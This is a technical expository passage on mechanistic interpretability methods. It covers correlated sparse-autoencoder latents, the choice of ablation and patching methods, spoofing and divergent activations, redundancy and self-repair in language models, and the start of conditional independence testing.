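Two latents can be related because they point in similar directions or because they fire on the same tokens. The cosine of the angle between two latents measures how similar their directions are, and it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Correlation measures how much they tend to fire together. In the five-feature experiment, feature 0 and feature 1 had a cosine of 0 but a correlation of 0.4. In the absorption toy model, the two latents had a cosine of 0.71 but never fired together.

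Directions can also be related for reasons other than co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the data. The network still arranged the cities' internal vectors so that a linear probe could recover a map of the country, because the task depends on the cities' coordinates.

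If the directions of two features overlap, their measurements can be correlated even when the features are independent. Suppose two independent features, X1 and X2, each have variance 1, and their unit-length directions have a cosine of 0.5. The dot product of the activation with each direction is X1 + 0.5·X2 for the first feature and 0.5·X1 + X2 for the second. These dot products have a correlation of 0.8. A researcher who measures features this way should therefore check the cosine before concluding that the model uses the features together.

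Cosine is more informative for matching latents between dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, cosine accounted for 87 percent of the variance in how similarly the latents fired. A moderate cosine doesn't rule out a match, though. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), one latent had cosines of only 0.65 and 0.79 with its counterparts in two retrained dictionaries, although all three responded most strongly to the same kind of text.

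Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured how often latents in the same dictionary fire together in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. Two independent latents that each fire on 1 percent of tokens should fire together on 1 token in 10,000. Many pairs fired together much less often than independence predicts, and some more often. Most latents were independent enough to interpret separately, but a small fraction formed clusters. Pairwise counts can't show whether two latents in a cluster are directly linked or both depend on a third. Distinguishing these cases requires a conditional test.

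In one Gemma cluster, a latent for "some of" and another for "all of" fired together on phrases with meanings between the two. The first fired more weakly and the second more strongly on "almost all of" than on "many of". Crediting only the stronger latent would miss this difference, because the meaning depends on the relative strength of both.

The clusters became smaller and rarer in wider dictionaries. Clarke and colleagues find this reassuring, since it suggests that researchers can interpret more of the latents in a wide dictionary one at a time. But absorption also increases with width, and it stops related latents from firing together. Some of the latents may therefore seem independent only because absorption masks the dependence between features, and researchers can't tell from counts of joint activation whether this is the case.

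Latents that look separate can still be hard to change separately. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tests SAEs on concepts with controlled correlations. Each latent corresponded to at most one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. Even when the concepts were uniformly distributed in the training data, steering a single latent generally affected many concepts. Different latents nevertheless acted on separate parts of the activation space.

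## What ablation and patching do to correlated activations

Resample ablation shuffles the language model's own activations rather than a probe's inputs. For each prompt, researchers replace a feature's value with its value on another prompt drawn at random, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the output changes. This is permutation importance applied to an internal part of a model, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) traces it back to the same statistical work. It shares the weakness that Hooker and Mentch found in shuffling, which is that the new value no longer fits the features around it.

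### Choosing the replacement value

Resampling is an alternative to zero ablation, which replaces the value with zero, and mean ablation, which replaces it with its average. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation to check that the findings don't depend on the ablation method.

Li and Janson call these three methods total ablations because the replacement value is independent of the prompt. Counterfactual ablation, which is activation patching from a matched prompt, is only a partial ablation because the matched prompt depends on the original one. In a common test, GPT-2 small must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The counterfactual prompt has the same wording but different names, so the replacement value still fits most of the context around the feature. In this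 respect the method resembles conditional permutation.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports a common argument for counterfactual ablation, that each part of the model only takes values it would really have on some input. This holds for each part separately, but not necessarily for combinations of parts. In the two-feature example, 2 is an ordinary value for X1 and −1.8 is an ordinary value for X2, but the two almost never occur together.

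The choice of counterfactual prompt also affects what the experiment tests. Mueller and colleagues note that if the second prompt replaces one name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model picks the right name over a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name. Researchers also have to design prompt pairs for each new task, and suitable pairs may not exist for broad behaviors.

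### Deletion and spoofing

Replacing an activation can damage the output in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model either processes the prompt as if it were a different one or receives a contradictory mixture of information that did not occur in training.

One example is a classifier with two possible inputs, each with its own label, that relies entirely on one component. If the component's information is removed, a sensible output is a 50 percent probability for each label. The loss, measured by KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), is then log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Only the first loss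 measures how much the component's information helped the classifier.

This distinction is separate from the usual worry that edits give later layers unnatural inputs. Activations in the same layer nearly determine one another, so Li and Janson argue that almost any internal edit creates a combination the model would never produce. This is harmless if later layers treat the new value like the old one. An edit can also produce a natural state and still be spoofing, if that state belongs to a different prompt.

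### The best constant

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done without the component, with everything else left as it was. Let M(X) be the model's normal output on prompt X, and M(X, a) its output when the component is held at the value a. Optimal ablation uses the constant that keeps the output closest to normal:

a* = the value of a that minimizes g(a) = E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

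L is the loss, and the minimum, g(a*), is the optimal loss gap. No total ablation method can have a smaller gap. Such a method draws its replacement A independently of the prompt, so the expected loss when A = a is g(a), which is at least g(a*). The method's gap is the average of g(a) over the draws of A, so it is also at least g(a*). The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the prompt.

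The two-feature example shows how much the methods can differ. Suppose the raw activation of each feature averages 3 and the toy model subtracts this average before using the activation. The table gives the squared error that each edit adds. It first covers X1 in case A, where the refusal score is X1 alone, and then X2 in the earlier model, which returns X2 when the features differ by 1.5 or more and X1 otherwise.

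| Replacement | X1 in case A | X2 in the switching model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 9.9 |
| Random prompt's value | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.52 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0.52 |
| Random value that fits the other feature | 0.38 | about 0 |

The mean is the optimal constant in case A because the output is linear in the feature and the loss is squared error. Li and Janson describe optimal ablation as an extension of mean ablation to models where this doesn't hold.

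The last column shows a limit of the method. The switching model almost never uses X2 on natural prompts, so deleting X2 should have no effect, and the whole 0.52 is spoofing. Holding X2 at its average makes the two features differ by 1.5 or more on 13 percent of prompts, and no other constant does better. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain when every possible value gives the model information.

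The optimal gap is also not a conditional importance score. In case A, X1 scores 1 rather than 0.19 because the frozen model can't learn to use X2 instead.

### GPT-2 small and later tests

Li and Janson compared the methods on the name task in GPT-2 small. They ablated each of its 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and each of its 12 MLP layers, which process every token separately. For the median component, the gap under optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the gap under zero ablation, 33.0 percent of the gap under mean ablation and 17.7 percent of the gap under resample ablation. Since the optimal constant also removes all information about the prompt, they attribute the other methods' excess over the optimal gap to spoofing. By this estimate, spoofing made up about 82 percent of the median component's gap under resample ablation.

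The methods also ranked the components differently. The gaps from optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with those from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.83 for resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation. This supports optimal ablation only if counterfactual ablation is a good standard, which Li and Janson think it is when suitable prompt pairs exist.

Li and Janson looked for circuits, small sets of components and connections that reproduce the model's behavior when everything else is ablated. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss gap 32 percent below the best under counterfactual ablation and 88 percent below the best under resampling. Part of this advantage may arise because optimal ablation trains its constants. A constant carries no information about which name to choose, but it could make later layers use a route they normally don't.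 Li and Janson concede that the method may elicit mechanisms the model did not use before, though they doubt that models have many unused mechanisms for complex tasks.

In later work, optimal ablation is one option among several. Mueller and colleagues include it as a baseline. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether circuits make the same mistakes as the full model. Optimal constants brought some circuits' errors closer to the model's on a task about Python documentation, but large gaps remained on the name task.

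Other recent papers show that the choice of replacement can reverse a conclusion. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed to work slightly better on the band of inputs they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling but in none under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that switching from counterfactual to mean ablation reduced the accuracy of two circuits for the documentation task to zero, while a circuit in another model still scored 0.92.

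Some findings depend less on the replacement value. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies how a model learns from examples to add 1 to every sum. When the researchers ablated the attention heads they believed were responsible, the model went back to ordinary addition on every test item, whether they replaced the heads' outputs with zero, the mean or values from a matched prompt.

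### Why patching leaves the natural region

Mixing parts of two natural activations can produce an unnatural one even when the coordinates are uncorrelated. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this with two coordinates. Suppose the natural activations fill a disk of radius r, and two of them, measured from its center, are (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disk because its distance from the center is √2·r, or about 1.41r.

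Their general theorem is that every convex region, except a box with sides parallel to the axes, contains some pair of activations whose mixture falls outside it. Correlation makes the problem worse because it narrows the region. If we patch X1 from a prompt with values (2, 1.8) into one with (−2, −1.8), we get (2, −1.8). The features now differ by 3.8, which is 8.5 times the standard deviation of their difference on natural prompts.

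Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three methods in real language models. One adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. Another replaces the activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third is a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction or larger subspace so that patching along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. The researchers compared edited and natural activations by earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance that one set of points must move to match the other. For all three methods, edited activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. The autoencoder's reconstruction error alone shifted the activations, since the researchers had not changed any latent.

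### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues stress that divergence alone does not invalidate a method. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, any change v with W·v = 0 leaves the result unchanged. Divergence is also harmless to many claims if later layers use only the sign of a feature and the edit changes only its size. It is harmful when it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, because the output can then support a hypothesis for the wrong reason.

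One paper constructs a small network with three hidden units that assigns an input to class A if any unit is active. The third unit is silent on all natural inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes to two inputs from class B makes the network assign both to class A, as intended. For one input, the change works through the first unit, which some natural members of class A also use. For the other, it works only through the third unit. A researcher who checked only the predicted class would count both edits as successes.

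As a safeguard, they suggest moving the edited activation to the nearest point among the weighted averages of natural class A activations. This removes the misleading effect, but it also removes the effect on the other input, even though that effect never used the silent unit. Both edited activations move to the midpoint between class A's two natural activations, and the network does not assign that midpoint to class A. An average of natural activations can itself be unnatural, so this check can reject an edit without showing that it used a hidden pathway.

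An edit may also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same edit produces class A when an additional input is below 0.75 and a third class when it is above. Without the edit, the network produces the third class only when that input exceeds 1. Testing every context is infeasible, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far edits diverge and testing them in several contexts.

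They also propose a training loss that keeps DAS closer to natural activations. Suppose an edit should give one variable the value u and leave another at w. They average natural activations in which the variables have exactly those values, call the average h_CL, and penalize the edited activation ĥ for its distance from it:

L_CL = ½·‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½·cos(ĥ, h_CL)

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding small multiples of this penalty to the usual DAS loss reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the edits. In a synthetic task, training on the penalty alone, applied only to the directions that matter for the output, reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. The learned directions also worked better on classes that were not in the training data.

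Grant and colleagues caution that smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways. The method also requires natural examples of the target combination of feature values. Even in the language-model experiment, the data set contained few suitable examples, so they had to generate them. If two features almost never separate, there may be no natural examples of a combination such as X1 = 2 with X2 = −1.8 to average.

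### A patch through a dormant direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had earlier described a specific way for a patch to mislead. The paper's toy network copies its input x into two hidden units, h1 and h3, and keeps a third, h2, at zero. The output is 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. h1 is perfectly correlated with h3 but has no effect on the output, so it resembles X2 in case A with exact copies.

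Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from a run where it was 5, along the direction that points equally toward h1 and h2. The two runs differ in that direction only because of h1, but the patch adds 2 to both units, changing the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched h3. The difference between the runs comes from h1, which has no influence on the output, but the patch changes the output through h2, which is normally dormant.

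Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. On the name task, some attention heads encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this information to copy the other name. An MLP layer lies between them, and earlier research had found that it contributed little. Yet when Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in that layer with DAS, patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent, measured in log odds. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5 percent. Patching the whole layer increased the preference by 8 percent.

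For comparison, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching along this direction reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, enough to reverse it on average. The reduction was 127.5 percent after they removed the part of the direction that the name-copying heads cannot read, and 123.6 percent when they patched the whole stream. They therefore recommend looking for features in the residual stream, where information can't bypass the edit at that token position.

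Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They see such effects as facts about how a network represents information, and they argue that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. They apply the test to h3, which everyone agrees carries the signal in the toy network. After they remove the part of that direction that can't affect the output, a patch from 5 into 1 raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20 percent of the full effect.

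That figure depends on the length of the direction we patch. Removing part of the direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues use the shortened vector as it is. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their experiments, the patch gives 5 again, but the illusory direction then passes the test too. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, a larger share than h3 keeps. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't identify the faithful direction in this toy network, and the case for an illusion has to rest on the evidence from GPT-2.

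Wu and colleagues consider Makelov and colleagues' evidence from the MLP layer weak. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also note that a fall in a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50 percent in log odds. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one component that moves the log odds halfway is significant. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they succeeded in 70 percent of cases in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP layer. Both groups thus agree that the model does not keep this information in the MLP layer.

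Researchers still disagree about how to describe the layer. It might contain two real signals that cancel each other until the patch disturbs the balance. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely, partly because they found an even stronger direction of this kind after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. Structure learned in that layer cannot explain an effect that occurs even when its weights are random.

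### Which claims survive an unnatural edit

One could object that it matters little whether an edit is unnatural, since the edited activations still run through the model's real weights. Breaking the correlation is also the purpose of the experiment, since only an edit can show which of two exact copies the model reads.

The toy examples partly support this objection. In case A, the patched values (2, −1.8) are far outside the natural range, yet the refusal score is 2, as the model's rule gives. The software library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), based partly on Grant and colleagues' work, flags patched activations that lie far from natural ones and classifies those with large effects as pernicious. It would probably classify this patch as pernicious, even though the patch reveals the true mechanism. In Makelov and colleagues' network, patching h3 gives the hidden values (1, 0, 5), which no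 input produces either. Distance from natural activations therefore doesn't distinguish the faithful patch from the misleading one.

One patch takes effect through h3, which varies with x on natural inputs, and the other through h2, which never varies on those inputs. Makelov and colleagues made a similar check in GPT-2 small and found that the MLP layer's contribution to the signal barely distinguished the two name orders before the patch but strongly distinguished them afterward. A claim about the normal mechanism needs evidence that the parts carrying an edit's effect also respond to the feature when nothing has been edited.

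A claim about an edit's effect, such as "Adding this direction makes the model refuse," doesn't require evidence about how the edit causes that effect, because the claim can be true whatever the mechanism.

Successfully editing a fact in a model is poor evidence of where the model stores it. Makelov and colleagues showed that in many layers of GPT-2 XL, an edit using directions that normally have no influence closely approximates a well-known method for rewriting facts in a model's weights. This explains why the method can work even in layers that do not seem to hold the fact.

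How important a feature appears to be depends on the value that replaces its activation, as the GPT-2 results show. Agreement between several methods is evidence that a feature matters as much as they indicate, but it isn't proof. In the switching model, for example, all four total ablations overstate the importance of X2 because their replacement values don't take X1 into account.

An edit that doesn't change the model's behavior is hard to interpret, because the model may not use the feature, or another component may have compensated for its removal.

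## Redundancy, backup and interaction between features

An effect is overdetermined when it has several causes that are each sufficient by themselves. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from the philosophy of causation to warn interpretability researchers about this problem. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have shattered the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause.

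### OR gates, AND gates and preemption

Suppose the features "harmful request" (X1) and "about to refuse" (X2) are each either on or off. They form an OR gate if the model refuses whenever at least one is on, and an AND gate if it refuses only when both are on. In the table, the removals start from a prompt where both features are on, and the additions start from one where both are off.

| The model refuses if | Remove X1 | Remove X2 | Remove both | Add X1 | Add X2 |
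|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 is on | complies | refuses | complies | refuses | complies |
| X1 or X2 is on | refuses | refuses | complies | refuses | refuses |
| X1 and X2 are on | complies | complies | complies | complies | complies |

Removing either feature alone gives neither feature any credit in the OR gate and gives each feature full credit in the AND gate. Adding either feature alone does the reverse, giving each feature full credit in the OR gate and none in the AND gate. Shapley values give each feature half the credit in both gates, so they don't distinguish the two gates.

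*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that activation patching in only one direction can miss part of a circuit. Patching values from an altered prompt into the original run (noising) can't recover a complete OR gate, and patching original values into the altered run (denoising) can't recover a complete AND gate. Either direction works if the inputs' effects add up. Mueller recommends using both directions, and counting a feature as a cause if removing it weakens the behavior or injecting it produces it.

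In preemption, one cause produces the effect, and a second would have produced it if the first had not. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. A model with a feature and a perfect backup gives the same results as the OR gate in every column of the table. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look inside the unedited run to see which feature contributes. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the first cause but not the backup. This is true only if the backup is incomplete, because with a perfect backup, ablating the first cause would not change the output.

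Whether two features look redundant can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose the log odds of refusal are −3 when both features are off, and each feature adds 6. The probability of refusal is then 5 percent with neither feature, 95 percent with one and 99.99 percent with both. When both are on, removing one barely changes the probability, but it lowers the log odds by 6, half of the total effect. Mueller notes that causes in neural networks usually add up in this way, which makes each one discoverable, and that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

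Mueller argues against accepting a few missed redundant causes in exchange for a faster search, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the search would then keep missing the same kinds.

### Correlated features need not be redundant

Features can vary together across prompts without being causally redundant, because redundancy depends on how the model responds when one of them is missing. In case B, where the refusal score is X1 + X2, the features have a correlation of 0.9 but neither is causally redundant. On a prompt where X1 is 2 and X2 is 1.8, setting X1 to 0 lowers the score from 3.8 to 1.8. Their conditional importance is low (0.19) only because they are correlated.

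Features can also be redundant without being correlated. Suppose each input feature of the OR gate is on for half of 1,000 prompts, independently of the other. The model refuses 750 prompts. Both features are on for 250 of those, and the model would still refuse them if only one feature were removed.

With an OR gate, redundancy hides a feature's effect more often when the features are positively correlated. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts with a correlation of 0.9, both features fired on 475 prompts and each fired alone on 25. The model would refuse 525 prompts, and removing X1 would change the answer on only 25 of them, or 5 percent. If the features were independent, removing X1 would change 250 of 750 refusals, or 33 percent. With an AND gate, the correlated features would produce 475 refusals, and removing X1 would stop them all.

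### Why removing a part can change so little

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) presented the first systematic evidence that language models compensate for missing parts. They ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts and ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They then compared two measures of the layer's importance, both based on the logit of the model's top answer (the raw score that the model converts into a probability). The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers respond.

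McGrath and colleagues found that, on most prompts, ablating a layer lowered the top answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. The drop should have been at least that large, since later layers build on earlier ones. After the ablation, another attention layer often contributed more to the logit, and late MLP layers, which normally lower it, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

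A logit can fall by less than a deleted component's direct effect even when no backup has taken over that component's job. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that reacts by subtracting 0.7x. Deleting the first component also removes the reaction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The first component's direct effect is x and its total effect is 0.3x, and both figures are correct.

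Rushing and Nanda also tested smaller parts of models, individual attention heads, on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect when the head is deleted. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

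Part of this repair is simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides its final activation by a number proportional to the activation's length. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the outputs of other components, so deleting it shortens the activation, and the division then enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, the logit changes by

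Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the divisor shrinks by 2 percent, so that S/S′ is about 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, and rescaling alone has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough figure. They suggest holding the divisor fixed during ablation or avoiding zero ablation, which changes it most.

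Models also have real backups. On the name task in GPT-2 small, some heads copy the correct name, and others begin to do so only when researchers remove the first group. Rushing and Nanda report that these backup heads also copy names in other kinds of text, so they do more than serve as backups. One possible explanation is that an early head both copies the name and signals that it has done so, and a later head copies the name when that signal is missing.

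Layers can also counteract each other in an unedited model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families. The cosine between the two contributions averaged about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes wrote in the missing contribution's direction instead, mostly early in the network. They caution that the response to removal may come from a separate mechanism. GPT-2 has backup heads but lacks the reversal pattern, so the pattern can't account for all self-repair.

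Such reversals matter for attribution because an SAE latent may represent something that the next layer is about to remove. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who survives a falling boulder by ducking. The boulder causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a feature can have almost no total effect on the output even if it strongly affects a later feature that strongly affects the output.

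### Deleting a single latent

SAE latents are much smaller components than heads or layers, and ablating one often changes little. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026), a study of how Gemma-3-4B represents its assistant persona, reports a preliminary check in which ablating a single latent rarely changed the behavior already linked to it. The paper gives no count. It suggests that several latents may share one concept, and that the model can recover the same information from other tokens.

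Danilov and colleagues used steering because it can reveal a latent's effect even if other latents carry the same information. But steering can change the text even along random directions. Of the 150 they tried, 86 changed it consistently enough to pass the same test as the real latents. Some real latents made the model act more like an assistant, but none of the 86 did, so strong steering alone does not explain that effect.

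Deleting a latent can have a reliable effect that is too small to change the model's answer, so the ablation result is compatible with the findings of a larger study. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined latents that each respond to a single word or number. In 178 of 208 layers tested across several models and dictionaries, deleting such a latent lowered its token's logit significantly more than deleting a comparable random latent. The effect was typically small. For ordinary nouns, the largest category, the logit fell by 0.06 on average, and only 13 percent of the latents changed it by more than 0.1. The average fall was larger for numbers and digits, at 0.52.

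Cho and colleagues also checked whether the rest of the activation still pointed to the token after the deletion. They converted the edited activation directly into token scores and counted how often the token's rank stayed within twice its previous value. The rank stayed within that limit for 96 to 98 percent of latents in the LlamaScope dictionaries, compared with mostly 62 to 71 percent in the other families. LlamaScope was trained on different language models, so this gap may not come from the dictionaries alone. But the rates also differed between two dictionaries for the same model, Gemma-3-1B, at 91 and 68 percent. Whether a latent looks redundant therefore depends partly on which dictionary it comes from.

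### Removing subsets of 16 latents

Testing latents in combination can reveal redundancy that deleting them one at a time misses. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) ask how well the effects of individual latents predict their joint effect.

1. Take the 16 most active latents at one layer and token.
2. Choose a random subset to keep, with a 50 percent chance for each latent, and subtract the contributions of the others. Leave the rest of the activation alone, including the part that the SAE does not reconstruct.
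3. Run the remaining layers and record a score for the behavior, such as the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one.
4. Repeat this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets. Fit a simple model to 256 of the results and test it on the other 128.

The first-order model has a constant and one number for each latent, and it predicts a subset's score by adding up the numbers of the latents that remain. Let g(S) be the measured score when the subset S remains, and a(S) the best prediction of this kind. The additivity residual is the share of the variation that adding up can't explain:

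SAR₁ = E[(g(S) − a(S))²] / Var(g(S))

In the OR gate, the four subsets score 0, 1, 1 and 1, with a variance of 3/16. The best additive model starts at 0.25 and adds 0.5 for each feature, so it predicts 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25. Every prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 1/16 and the residual is 1/3 of the variance. Each feature receives 0.5, although removing either one alone from the full set doesn't change the score.

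The AND gate also has a residual of 1/3. The gates differ in the pair's interaction, which is the score with both features, minus the two scores with only one, plus the score with neither. It is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR gate and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the AND gate. A negative interaction means that the features partly replace each other, and a positive one means that each has more effect when the other is present. The residual squares the interaction, so it measures its size but not its sign.

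Ma and colleagues tested three language models on six behaviors, including copying a name, recalling a fact and matching a verb to its subject. Across the 18 combinations, the median residual ranged from 1.5 to 8 percent, so single effects explained most of the variation. Residuals were usually larger at earlier layers, where more computation remains. For factual recall in Llama-3.1 8B, the residual was 28 percent at layer 8 and 9 percent at layer 27.

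Low residuals might only mean that the remaining layers respond almost linearly to any change. To check this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them. These rotations kept the same subspace and total, so the full set still gave the original activation. The SAE's own latents had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings, but the size of the gap varied. In Mistral-7B, the medians were 2 percent for the latents and 12 percent for the mixtures on verb agreement, but 6.5 and 6.6 percent on comparing numbers.

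The choice of latents thus matters, but this doesn't show that they are the model's true units. If one latent had nearly all the effect, the score would depend almost entirely on a single on-off choice, and an additive model would fit it almost perfectly. Rotating the latents would spread that effect over many mixtures, which alone could raise the residual.

Next, Ma and colleagues added a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents. Rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the held-out subsets, rose in all 18 settings, from an average of 0.9782 to 0.9959. Adding 120 random three-way terms instead worked less well, so the improvement did not come just from having more terms. The gain was small because the additive model already ranked the subsets almost correctly.

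Interactions mattered far more for steering. Ma and colleagues applied 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. An additive model, which sums the directions' separate effects, left 64 percent of the variation unexplained and had a rank fidelity of only 0.59. Adding pairwise interaction terms raised rank fidelity to 0.78 overall but lowered it in 4 of the 14 subject areas. Some of the interaction may come from using accuracy as the measure, since it changes only when the model's top-ranked answer changes.

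Random subsets also separate latents that normally fire together. For any two of the 16, half of the samples keep one and remove the other, even if the two always fire together on natural text. An average sample lacks eight of the prompt's strongest latents. The residual therefore describes how the model responds to heavy deletion, and some of the interactions it counts may never matter in normal use. Ma and colleagues also tried milder edits in nine settings. Halving the size of each removal lowered the residual in eight of those settings, which suggests that latents combine more simply when the activation stays closer to its natural state.

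### Removing the whole group

Removing both inputs of an OR gate stops the refusals that removing either one alone doesn't stop. Group ablation can therefore show that a behavior depends on a set of latents even if each one looks dispensable on its own. Like a grouped importance score, though, it doesn't identify which latents in the set matter. In the first table, removing both features has the same result under all three rules, including the one that ignores X2.

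The result also depends on whether researchers want a group of features that can produce the behavior or one whose removal stops it. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, the smallest circuit that reproduces a behavior includes every input of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate, and the reverse is true of the smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behavior. Two research teams could therefore correctly report different circuits for the same model.

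Finding the group is difficult because the number of possible sets doubles with each added latent. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds the set one component at a time, choosing each by its effect. This works for an incomplete backup, since removing the first component makes the backup's effect visible. It can miss a true OR gate, because removing either input alone has no effect. Latents that often fire together are natural candidates for a group, but features can be redundant without being correlated.

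A group that covers only one layer or token may also be too small, because later layers can compensate and other tokens can carry the same information. But removing a larger group also removes unrelated information and increases the risk of spoofing. A large drop in the behavior is therefore weak evidence that the group matters, unless removing a random group of equally active latents reduces the behavior less.

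Once researchers have a small group of latents, they can test every subset. Five latents require only 32 runs per prompt, which is enough to distinguish OR gates, AND gates and simple sums on that prompt. Even a complete set of runs can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption, because both give the same outputs. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the component that acts in the intact network or to those that would compensate for its loss. To explain a particular refusal, researchers should credit the component that acted, but to predict what happens after its removal, they have to include the backups.

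## Conditional tests applied to internal features

An SAE can supply tens of thousands of latents as candidate explanations for a behavior. Some will appear to predict the behavior by chance, and others only because they are correlated with a latent that really does. LOCO and conditional permutation estimate how much a feature adds beyond the others, but a small positive estimate may be noise. A conditional independence test is a rule for deciding whether the feature adds anything, with a limit on the rate of false positives.

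### The hypothesis

Let Y be the behavior, X_j the feature of interest and X_−j all the other features on the researcher's list. The null hypothesis is

Y ⊥ X_j | X_−j

or "Y is independent of X_j given X_−j". For someone who already knows the other features, learning X_j then doesn't change the probability of any outcome:

p(y | x_j, x_−j) = p(y | x_−j)

*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) calls a feature null if the outcome is independent of it given the other features, and relevant otherwise. In case A, the refusal score is X1 alone, so X1 is relevant and X2 is null. In case B, the score is X1 + X2, so both are relevant.

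The definition becomes unhelpful when the other features determine X_j exactly. In an example from Candès and colleagues, X3 equals X1 − X2 and the outcome depends on X1 + X2. Any two of these features determine the third, so all three are null, although together they contain the whole signal. Adding a little independent noise to X3 makes X1 and X2 non-null. An SAE latent may likewise be null only because the list includes enough other features to determine it.

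### Why no test works without assumptions

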